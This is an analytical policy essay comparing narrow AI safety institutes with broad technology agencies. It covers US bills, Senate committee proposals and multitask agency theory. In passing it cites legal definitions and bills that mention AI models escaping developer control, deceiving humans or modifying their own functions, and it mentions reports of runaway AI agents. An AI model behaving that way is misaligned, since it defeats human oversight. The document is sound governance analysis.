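# Narrow AI Safety Bodies versus Broad Emerging Technology Agencies

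## The two designs and how to compare them

Governments began to found public bodies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes that November, and Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted five more jurisdictions with something similar by October 2024. Older, general technology agencies also work on AI. A government that wants its officials to keep working on the worst AI risks can therefore choose between two designs. A narrow AI body has a mandate that covers only AI, whether it advises, tests or regulates. A broad technology body covers AI along with other emerging technologies, such as gene synthesis, quantum computing or new communications networks.

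### Frontier models and catastrophic risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) at a given time. A catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, vast damage or loss of human control, through misuse or the system's own behaviour. Loss of control has a fairly settled meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

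Legislators need more precise definitions than these. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

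Fifty casualties is a low threshold for a catastrophe. In 2004, the American judge Richard Posner reserved the word for threats to human survival, which excluded even pandemics that kill tens of millions. Officials who say they work on catastrophic risk may mean anything between the two.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People call a public body narrow because it handles few technologies, handles few kinds of risk, or is separate from larger organisations. A body can have one of these properties without the others.

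A body that covers only AI can still cover many kinds of risk, because AI is one technology only in a loose sense. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening raise shared worries about fairness and transparency, while a general-purpose model can draft contracts, write computer code or tell children stories, and each use has its own dangers. Bengio and colleagues discuss scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images in the same volume as biological weapons. Officials in an AI-only body could spend the whole year on fraud or child safety without leaving their mandate. The European Union's AI Office comes closest to this breadth, since it regulates the whole AI market and assigns AI safety to one of several units.

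The British, American and Japanese institutes began with a tighter remit, and Araujo and colleagues stress that none had "catch-all" duties for AI. They defend this restriction, arguing that sectoral agencies can handle AI's effects in their own fields, but the most advanced models change so fast that governments need a dedicated body to keep up. Such a remit can still change even if the body keeps covering the same technology. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the UK institute moved from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns within 15 months.

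Some of the work may not concern risk. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns the US institute to test for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST also asks it to assess the state of international competition and to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American firms.

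How separate an AI body is depends on where it sits. Many sit inside a larger department or agency, their host. The US institute's host is NIST, which does much other work. In August 2026, for example, NIST announced that its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure would join a national effort to speed up AI innovation (NIST, 2026). The US institute is thus a narrow unit inside a broad technology body. So is Safeguarded AI, a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work in many fields.

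The think tank SCSP treats location as a separate choice in *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, which compares a standalone agency, an office within an existing agency and a unit in the White House. An office within an existing agency would be cheaper than a new agency and could use the host's legal authority, but the host's earlier mission might constrain it. Being separate from other departments does not guarantee insulation, meaning design features that keep politicians at a distance, such as fixed terms, a board or a location outside the ministries. A White House unit, for example, would be outside every department but very close to the president.

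The table shows where eight bodies fall on these axes and lists their powers. The Japanese entry describes the position in 2024. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, no longer exists.

| Body | Technologies | Risks or subjects | Place in government | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute (CAISSI) | AI only | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; foreign competition | Inside NIST | Tests, by voluntary agreement |
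| UK institute | AI only | Security risks of advanced models | Inside the science and technology ministry | Tests, by voluntary agreement |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | AI only | Safety of advanced AI | Inside an information-technology agency | Advises; studies test methods |
| EU AI Office | AI only | The whole AI market, with a safety unit | Inside the European Commission | Regulates and tests |
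| NIST | Many | Measurement, standards, innovation | Inside the Commerce Department | Advises and tests |
| ARIA | Many | Research, including one AI safety programme | Agency of its own | Funds research |
| California Office of Emergency Services | No technology remit | Emergencies of all kinds, including AI incidents | State government | Collects mandatory AI incident reports |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Many | Questions from Congress | Office of its own in Congress | Advised |

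California's emergency office fits neither design. It handles many kinds of hazards and does not specialize in technology, yet Senate Bill 53 requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days of discovering them. So a government can give officials a duty limited to catastrophic AI risk without creating a narrow AI body.

### Advising, testing and regulating

An adviser writes reports that others may ignore. A tester runs models through set tasks to find out what they can do, so it needs access to them. A regulator can impose binding duties on firms and punish those that break them.

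Araujo and colleagues argue that by staying out of regulation, the early institutes avoided heavy procedure and the political fights that surround a large industry. But a tester without legal powers depends on the companies' consent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that the UK institute won enough trust to test models before release, but that the same closeness creates a risk of regulatory capture (a regulator or tester coming to serve the industry it watches) and reduces the willingness to enforce rules. A regulator has a firmer legal basis, but the firms it oversees have more reason to lobby to weaken it.

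These differences can make comparisons misleading. If the EU AI Office outlives the US institute, the number of technologies covered could not explain why, since both cover only AI, but the Office's regulatory powers might. Comparing a small testing institute with a large multi-technology regulator presents the same problem, because the two differ in power, size and legal footing as well as breadth. An agency's place in government is also linked to its powers. SCSP notes that a White House unit could not regulate directly and would have to work through other agencies.

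### Four measures

Survival is the plainest measure. Termination means the end of an agency as a distinct organisation, even if some of its functions pass to another; a new name alone does not count. Researchers often express the danger as a hazard rate, the probability that an agency ends in a given period, given that it has survived until then:

h(t) = P(agency ends in year t | agency still exists at the start of year t)

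With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Most AI bodies are too young for such statistics, so observers have to look for earlier signs: budget cuts, long vacancies at the top, and the lack of a statutory basis. A body has a statutory basis if the legislature created it by an act. A body that rests on an executive order or a minister's decision is easier to abolish, because a successor can reverse it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill in June 2026 that would give the US institute a statutory basis.

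A body can survive but undergo mission drift, a lasting shift in its actual work away from its founding purpose. Evidence of drift comes from comparing successive mandates, task lists and project budgets with the founding document. A change of name only suggests drift. Drift does not always reduce work on catastrophic risks. For example, when a government narrows an institute's focus from safety in general to national security, the institute may drop its work on bias and fairness and devote a larger share of its work to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

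Expertise is the depth of the staff's technical knowledge. Observers can count specialists, note their fields, track departures and check whether the leaders have technical backgrounds. Expertise dilution occurs when specialists are too few, spread over too many subjects or led by non-specialists. Head counts can be misleading because some of the staffing models that SCSP lists rely on visiting fellows, outside contractors or a separate research centre. A body with a small permanent staff may be able to draw on a good deal of outside knowledge, but it can lose that knowledge quickly when contracts end.

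Attention is the share of a body's staff time, money, publications and leaders' time that goes to a given risk. It bears most directly on the choice between the designs, but outsiders can see very little of it. Comparisons should also include the number of people involved. A body of 1,000 people that assigns 5% of its staff to catastrophic AI risk has 50 people working on it, while a 12-person unit that does nothing else has 12. Supporters of broad bodies can point to the larger number, but opponents can reply that a new director could move those 50 people to other work without closing anything.

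Published work is the usual proxy for staff time, but counting it takes judgement. NIST's list of the US institute's output includes a draft on measuring "uplift" (the extra help a model gives someone with a task), advice on incident response, and assessments of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. An assessment of a Chinese model could count as safety work, trade rivalry or both. An apparent lack of publications is just as hard to interpret. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the institute had stopped publishing its research, yet NIST has the draft on uplift open for comment until February 2027. Perhaps the institute still publishes guidance but not test results, a difference that a simple count of documents would hide.

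### Why rare harms lose attention

The best-known evidence on the politics of prevention comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined federal spending records with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for the 3,141 US counties. They compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

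Healy and Malhotra offer several possible reasons why voters reward relief more than preparation, without testing them against each other. Relief often goes to particular people as payments, while a flood defence is shared by everyone, and relief gets news coverage. The benefit of preparation may come years later, when someone else holds office. Nobody can observe the damage that a disaster would have done without the preparation. This last difficulty applies almost unchanged to AI. If testers find that a model helps with a pathogen and its developer repairs the safeguard, the testers cannot prove that this prevented an attack. The rest of the analogy is looser. Floods recur, so voters and officials can learn from the last one. The study is also about how presidents fare in elections, which affects a technical agency only through its budget and instructions.

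The lack of experience probably makes matters worse for AI. Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that people neglect very rare catastrophes because no recent example comes to mind, because concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and because penalties deter little when a disaster could destroy the institutions that impose them. A crisis ordinarily prompts a new risk policy, as Wiener observes in slides for the OECD, but a catastrophe that can happen only once has no earlier crisis to prompt one. He expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks. If he is right, a body that bases its priorities on public concern will spend too little time on these risks, whether it is narrow or broad.

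However, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, finds more public interest in preparedness than legislators assume. If so, politicians who misread their voters are partly at fault. Wiener himself, in a 2005 review of Posner's *Catastrophe*, mentions psychological research in which people overstate rare risks they dread and neglect routine ones. AI that escapes human control may be one of those dreaded risks.

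Firms have mixed motives too. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create, and that each party tends to invest too little in making society more resilient because the benefits are spread so widely. The costs of oversight fall on very few companies. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that Senate Bill 53 covers about five to eight. A handful of rich companies can organise far more easily than a public whose members each gain a little safety.

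By late 2026, though, some people were asking for the work. ABC News describes growing public anxiety after reports of AI agents out of control, questions from Congress about the US institute's missing reports, and a call from OpenAI, one of the largest developers, for more money and support for the institute. These demands followed visible incidents, which draw officials' attention to the kind of harm that has just occurred. Someone who works on engineered pathogens has no such incident to point to. In a narrow AI body, that person competes for staff and money with colleagues who work on fraud, child safety or runaway agents. In a broad technology body, they also compete with colleagues who work on quantum computing and gene synthesis.

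## The cases made for each design, and the bills that follow them

Americans have argued since at least 2021 about which public body should oversee AI. Some want an agency that deals only with AI, some want one for digital services or new technologies in general, and others would leave the work to existing regulators. Most people in this debate focused on consumers, competition or jobs. Few asked which design would keep officials working on catastrophic risks year after year, so their arguments bear on that question only indirectly.

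### A dedicated AI agency

The economist Anton Korinek made an early case for a new agency in *Why We Need a New Agency to Regulate Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 Brookings paper. He distinguished two ways people can lose control of an AI system. The operator may fail to make the system do what they want, or the system may serve its operator well while harming everyone else. Korinek used Facebook as his example and looked ahead to much more capable systems. An agency that handles today's small failures might learn how to prevent large ones, but the small failures might also take up all its time.

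The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, makes the most direct argument about attention in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023). It argues that a standalone agency would gather expertise and institutional memory in one place and would be less likely to neglect AI than a department that already had many other duties. SCSP gives no example of a mission neglected in this way, and it does not recommend the standalone agency, which is one of several options in the memo. It starts from the view that government should regulate AI sector by sector, with a new authority to help identify the most consequential uses, whether beneficial or harmful.

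SCSP lists several drawbacks of a new agency besides its higher setup cost. The agency could duplicate the work of sector regulators or draw that work away from them. If two bodies review the same system, the second may approve whatever the first decided. An independent agency and executive departments also cannot give each other orders, so common rules across the government would depend on voluntary cooperation.

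Institutional memory also depends on how the agency hires. According to SCSP, an agency would lose the most memory with visiting fellows, less with outside contractors, who may come back for later reviews, and the least with permanent staff, who cost more and may lose touch with what companies are doing. An AI-only agency that relied on fellows could therefore lose institutional memory even if its mandate stayed fixed.

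Kurtz (2024), in *Regulating Into the Void*, proposes a more modest body, an independent federal research agency without regulatory authority. Kurtz identifies two major threats from generative AI, technological dislocation and existential catastrophe, and weighs what existing agencies can do about them against the benefits and costs of a new one. Kurtz argues that a research agency would address the unmet threats without disproportionate cost. Even this agency would have to divide its time between the two threats, and it could neglect existential catastrophe because, unlike job losses, that threat doesn't produce monthly statistics or complaints from voters.

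Supporters of a dedicated agency have a good argument against relying on existing regulators. A transport regulator oversees AI in vehicles and a medical regulator oversees AI in medical devices, but a frontier model may be able to help someone make a pathogen before anyone has put it to a particular use, and no sector regulator is clearly responsible for that risk. Supporters can also use SCSP's point about neglected missions against a broad digital agency, which would have to cover social media, online shopping and later technologies as well as AI.

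### A broader technology agency

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposes one agency for both digital platforms and AI services. He notes that many of the same companies lead in both. He also thinks the existing laws are outdated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices, and its main statute dates from 1914.

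Wheeler cares more about how the agency would work than about its name. The agency's staff would first identify a risk and estimate its size, because AI in online games has very different effects from AI that touches national security. They would then bring in industry experts to help write a code of conduct, and the agency would decide whether the code was good enough. It would then check whether firms followed the code and penalise those that did not.

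This procedure could address catastrophic risks, but only if the agency's leaders put them on the list. Wheeler warns about harms in general terms and draws his lessons from the early digital era, when companies made the rules and the public bore the consequences. He also wants the agency to promote AI innovation, which has many more supporters in industry than preventing rare disasters does.

Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado turned a similar idea into the Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022, and revised it in 2023 to cover AI more explicitly. The president would appoint five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and they could make special rules for platforms they considered systemically important. Congress did not pass the bill. A commission built around platforms might have been slow to notice a dangerous model from a developer that did not run a large platform.

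The broadest proposal came from work on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology* (2009), J. Clarence Davies, a former official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), argued that existing agencies were too weak and fragmented to cope with fast-changing technologies. He proposed merging six of them, including the EPA, into a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection that would do research and forecasting as well as regulate. The department was never created, but his reasoning is still an objection to any agency limited to one technology, because officials may have to start again when the next one arrives.

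Supporters of a broad agency can point to dangers that cross technologies. A model that helps to design a pathogen is more dangerous if companies will synthesise the DNA without checking the order. Officials who covered both AI and gene synthesis could work on whichever safeguard was weaker. A broad agency could also keep its AI specialists employed when public interest in AI faded, as long as no director moved them to other work. In the same Brookings commentary, Wheeler argues against leaving AI to existing regulators. He says the FTC, the FCC and the financial regulators can each deal with effects in their own fields, but their separate decisions do not add up to a national policy.

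### No new agency

The free-market think tank R Street argues against both kinds of agency in its 2023 commentary *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. It notes that the United States already has 2.1 million federal civilian workers and more than 430 federal departments, and has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software or computers. Road-safety, drug and product-safety regulators can already order dangerous products off the market.

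R Street's main argument is that regulation depends on specialist knowledge. Congress delegates work to an agency because the agency's staff know things that Congress does not. AI has a common core of technical knowledge, and R Street accepts that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. But deciding whether and how to regulate a particular use requires knowledge of the field concerned, such as policing, transport or music, and people with that knowledge already work in dozens of agencies. An AI agency would have to hire its own experts in all of these fields, which would make it "a miniature version of all of government" and, in effect, a regulator of the whole economy.

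The argument is strong against an agency for every use of AI, but much weaker against a body that deals only with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Such a body would need the common technical core far more than knowledge of music or policing, and it would have no reason to supervise either field. R Street itself advises policymakers to look for high risks that neither social norms nor existing regulators address, though it would rather strengthen an existing agency than create a new one. It also writes of "so-called existential risks", which suggests that it would not give them high priority.

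Supporters of a broad agency could argue that testing whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon requires people who understand the weapon. Many of those people already work in the departments that handle nuclear security, defence and health. A new AI body would have to borrow them, compete for them or do without them.

R Street's other objection is regulatory capture. It argues that all agencies tend towards capture, but that the risk is highest for an agency that writes rules for one industry, since both the agency and the industry prefer not to be disrupted. Large AI companies that help to draft the rules can choose ones that small rivals and open-source developers cannot afford to follow. This argument gives little support to Wheeler's broad agency, even though the agency would oversee several industries, because many of the platform companies he wants it to regulate are also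 the leading AI developers.

IBM took a similar position at a Senate Judiciary hearing on 16 May 2023. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, called for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. When senators asked about a new agency, she preferred to build on the existing ones, but two other witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the psychologist Gary Marcus, supported a new agency. IBM had a commercial interest in its position, because it sells mainly to other businesses and a general AI regulator would have added another layer of rules for it. Altman also had an interest in his, if R Street is right about who benefits from licensing.

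Computer scientists disagreed about who should regulate AI. In 2023 Axios and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 213 computer science professors at American universities, and 37% chose a "Department of AI" as the best regulator. Even if the professors were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six or seven percentage points. The result shows that a dedicated department had real support among people who knew the technology, before any government had opened an AI safety institute. But technical knowledge of AI does little to prepare people to judge how government departments work over 20 years.

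### The bills before Congress

By late 2026 members of Congress had written several of these ideas into bills. Any that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The most ambitious bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence, including systems that someone could easily modify to reach it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

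The bill would also pause work on less powerful but still advanced systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, so the department would oversee more models than California does. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, and that a new scientific board would advise the department. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

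The pause would last until the department had a full staff and clear rules. Companies often want their regulator to be small, but here they would want the government to hire quickly, because they could not resume work until it did. Opponents of advanced AI would have reason to prefer slow hiring, which would prolong the pause. After the pause, companies would still need officials to process their applications, so they would have some reason to defend the department's budget, though they might defend the licensing staff more eagerly than the people who study loss of control.

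Casar's list of "precursor" traits would give the department a duty closely tied to catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call, the bill would ban systems that can deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits.

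Some people who want an AI agency do not support this bill. Marcus, who asked the Senate for an agency in 2023, still wants one, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country, though he is open to a temporary pause of several years. Wheeler had written in his commentary that trying to slow AI was as futile as trying to stop the sunrise. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, despite endorsements from current employees of AI companies. Democrats will control the Senate from January, but President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

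Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a more modest bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its backers include Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that developers' duties would depend on their size. These duties include independent audits, reports of serious incidents, risk-management plans and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill would replace a patchwork of state rules with national standards. A revised version would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department with a Senate-confirmed head.

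The FRONTIER Act avoids much of R Street's criticism. It covers a handful of companies, not the many uses of AI, so the new office would not become a regulator of the whole economy. But it does nothing to reduce the danger of capture, because those few companies would all deal with a single office. The national standards also make a failure by that office more serious. If they displaced state duties such as those in Senate Bill 53 and the federal office then lost interest, state officials might have no authority to take over.

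Other plans would make the US institute more secure. Roll Call reports that Obernolte also sponsors the House bill that would give the institute a statutory basis and authorise its funding. An earlier discussion draft, summarised by Representative Trahan's office, would have established the institute in the Commerce Department under a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary. Its main job would have been to write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, including protection against tampering and supply-chain threats.

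Whether the Senate confirms the head or the secretary picks a director could affect how much attention catastrophic risks get. A confirmation hearing lets senators ask a nominee in public how they would handle those risks, and a confirmed head has more standing inside the department. But confirmation takes time, and a president who dislikes the office can leave the post empty. ABC News reports that the US institute has gone without a permanent leader even though its director needs no Senate vote.

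Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead put AI evaluation in the Energy Department. Their bill, S. 2938, introduced in September 2025, would set up an evaluation programme there within 90 days of becoming law. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has experts on nuclear risks. Developers could not deploy an advanced AI system without meeting the programme's requirements, which include handing over information about the system's training and design. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

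According to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so its risk of termination would jump in a predictable year. The deadline would force legislators to review the programme, and they might strengthen it. But opponents could end it by blocking renewal, whereas abolishing a permanent body would require a new law. In September, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

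The idea of a special office inside a larger department predates these bills. In the previous Congress, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, that would have placed such an office in the Commerce Department, but it did not become law.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, is at the lighter end. Common Dreams reports that it would direct NIST to publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can safely deploy AI agents. This comes closest to R Street's advice to supplement existing agencies. The bill responds to visible incidents and does not address engineered pathogens. NIST could meet its obligation by publishing the guidelines and do nothing further.

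The table compares the main designs. All but the select committee would rest on an act of Congress.

| Proposal | Scope | Host | Head | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI | None: a new cabinet-level department | A cabinet secretary | Grants charters, approves releases, enforces the ban |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Developers of frontier models | Commerce Department | Senate-confirmed | Oversees audits, incident reports and risk assessments |
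| Discussion draft on the US institute | AI security | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary's appointee | Writes voluntary standards |
| S. 2938 | Advanced AI systems | Energy Department | Answers to the Energy Secretary | Evaluates systems; developers must take part |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Use of AI agents | NIST | NIST's director | Writes voluntary guidelines |
| Senate select committee | AI | The Senate | A senator | Holds hearings; other powers depend on the Senate |

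An act that authorises funding only permits the spending. Congress must provide the money through a separate appropriation, usually every year. SCSP suggests that fees from companies could cover part of an AI regulator's costs, but warns that an agency that depends on those fees may start trying to please the companies that pay them.

### Who in the Senate should watch AI

The Senate faces the same choice about its own organisation. Its Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee, which handles much besides AI, received both S. 2938 and the earlier bill for a review office. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee dedicated to coordinating AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

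Senator John Hickenlooper took up the idea in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen on 19 November, during the contest for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). His case is almost the same as SCSP's for a standalone agency. He argues that a select committee with enough power and resources would shine a "constant spotlight on AI" and help the Senate keep pace, while the other committees carried on with their work. He wants the next leader to have plans for outside testing and for cyber and biological risks, and to consider banning AI that improves itself.

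Senator Luján asked for a bipartisan committee, while Senator Hickenlooper argued that it would also help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. If Republicans see the committee as a Democratic campaign tool, they will have a reason to close it when they next win the Senate. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to put guardrails in place early in the next Congress.

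Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI in October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a basis for action on catastrophic risks "and other AI harms". Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights a federal role in testing. A select committee that could only hold hearings would leave such plans to Commerce, while one that could also send bills to the full Senate would compete with it.

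Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) raised another objection on 30 November in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Schumer held much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023, when he was majority leader. They consider this a serious mistake and want the Senate to work in public. Their complaint applies to any committee, however broad, but public hearings also make attention easier to track, because outsiders can count them and see when senators stop holding them. They add that more than half of voters in the midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Data centres raise electricity bills and use water, so a committee that followed those voters closely might spend much of its time on power lines before it turned to loss of control.

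### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how far the state should restrain companies, but much of it is about facts that the histories of other agencies could help settle.

SCSP thinks a mission may be neglected in an organisation with many duties, and Hickenlooper makes a similar assumption about Senate committees. Wheeler and Davies were willing to give one agency many subjects. Budgets and staff numbers should show whether rare and invisible risks lost out in older agencies with several missions, and whether they fared better in single-subject agencies. The same records might show whether those risks lost out to other technologies or to everyday problems with the same technology.

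R Street and the supporters of a dedicated agency disagree about what officials need to know to judge dangerous models. A central AI staff makes sense if they mostly need to understand AI, but the Energy Department or another existing agency may do the job better if they mostly need to understand viruses, power grids or nuclear weapons. Records of who carries out the tests and which specialists leave first would help decide between the two positions.

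The argument about capture depends on whether a regulator of one industry gives in to companies more often than a regulator of several. For AI, the comparison has to account for the overlap between AI developers and digital platforms. On durability, Davies's argument implies that an agency tied to one technology will become obsolete, while Sanders and Casar are counting on a cabinet department for AI being hard to abolish. Breadth may matter less to a body's survival than a statutory basis or insulation from outside pressure.

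## What formal models predict when one agency has many tasks

SCSP warns that an agency with many duties may neglect one of them. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1990s, modelling what happens when someone has several tasks and the people in charge can measure the results of only some. Their models were mostly about employees, teachers and contractors, but political scientists and lawyers have since applied the same reasoning to government agencies.

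### Why measured work crowds out unmeasured work

The best-known model comes from the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. A principal, such as an employer, delegates tasks to an agent, such as an employee, but cannot see how hard the agent works on each one. The principal has only imperfect measurements of the results and bases pay on them. With two tasks:

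pay = fixed wage + p1 × measured result of task 1 + p2 × measured result of task 2

The agent divides attention between the tasks, giving t1 to one and t2 to the other. The personal cost of this effort, C(t1 + t2), depends only on the total, so an extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. If an hour adds equally to either measured result, the agent will spend it on the task with the higher rate of pay. A principal who wants to use pay to get both tasks done must therefore offer the same rate for each:

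p1 = p2 = C′(t1 + t2)

Here C′ is the cost to the agent of one more hour.

If nobody can measure task 2, the principal cannot reward it, so p2 is zero, and any positive reward for task 1 leads the agent to put all their attention into task 1. If task 2 is essential, the principal does best to set p1 to zero as well and pay a fixed wage, even if task 1 is easy to measure. The agent still works for a fixed wage because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will divide that much effort as the principal asks. They use this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can check the date but not the builder's care, and a builder trying to earn the bonus would take less care.

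For a public agency, the principal is the legislature or the president, and the rewards are budgets, praise and promotions. Preventing an AI catastrophe is close to the unmeasurable task, since nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. If the model applies, politicians who want this work done should avoid rewarding the agency heavily for visible output. Keeping those rewards low is hard because newspapers, companies and voters also reward visible output, and a legislature cannot stop them.

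The prediction weakens if work on one task makes the others easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers who are responsible for both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they assume tests cannot. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, rewarding test results does less harm and may even help. The same may be true of some AI work. Officials who test models for hacking ability, a popular task, gain access and skills that they can also use to study loss of control. Officials who draft guidance on fraud gain much less that would help them study it.

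Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how a principal should divide many tasks between two equally able agents. The best arrangement gives one agent all the hardest-to-measure tasks, with weak rewards, and the other agent all the easiest-to-measure tasks, with strong rewards. This supports creating a separate body, but not necessarily an AI-only one, because it groups tasks by how easily outsiders can measure them rather than by technology. An office that covered only catastrophic risks, from both AI and engineered pathogens, would fit the result better than an AI-only body that also handled fraud and child safety.

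Models also show that an employer who cannot measure the main job well may do better to ban a side activity, even a valuable one, if the employee would otherwise spend too much time on it. A statute that forbids an AI body to take on consumer complaints could work the same way. Legislators could support it even if they think consumer complaints are important.

Holmstrom and Milgrom call their analysis of job design a first pass. They assume that each task is small, that the principal can group tasks freely, that errors in measuring different tasks are unrelated, and that nobody changes tasks over time. AI work is harder to split up, because the same test may show both how well a model writes ordinary code and how well it attacks a power grid.

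### Conflicting goals and blurred missions

Biber (2009), a law professor, applied the multitask model to American federal agencies in *Too Many Things to Do*. Biber predicts that an agency will do too little for a goal that is hard to measure and that conflicts with a more measurable one. This can happen even if industry has not captured the agency and its officials share Congress's goals. Congress cannot be sure that they do, so it has to judge them by results, which it can see only in part. Congress rewards and punishes agencies through budgets, hearings and changes to their jurisdiction, while the president can block their plans or dismiss appointees. These tools are cruder than a salesperson's commission and take up politicians' time.

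Conflict between tasks matters as well as measurement. The Federal Aviation Administration has had to promote air travel and keep it safe, and the Food and Drug Administration has to approve drugs both quickly and carefully. An AI-only body can face the same problem. The US institute has to test American companies' models and also guard those companies against foreign rules. A broad body whose technologies had little to do with each other might have less conflict between its tasks, although its staff would still compete for money. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) provides some statistical support for distinguishing between having many tasks and having conflicting ones. It reports that US agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms.

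Splitting an agency is one remedy, but Biber thinks it is often impractical because the goals are too closely connected. He also considers keeping the agency whole and having another one monitor it. The monitor might only comment on decisions, as a lobbyist would, or it might have the power to block them. The Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to having this power when it reviews whether other agencies' projects would wipe out an endangered species, and citizens can sue to enforce the rules. Such a veto puts more pressure on the first agency but causes delay and litigation. For AI, a government could leave most duties with a broad technology body and give a small AI office the right to comment on its decisions, or to block the few that bear on catastrophic risk.

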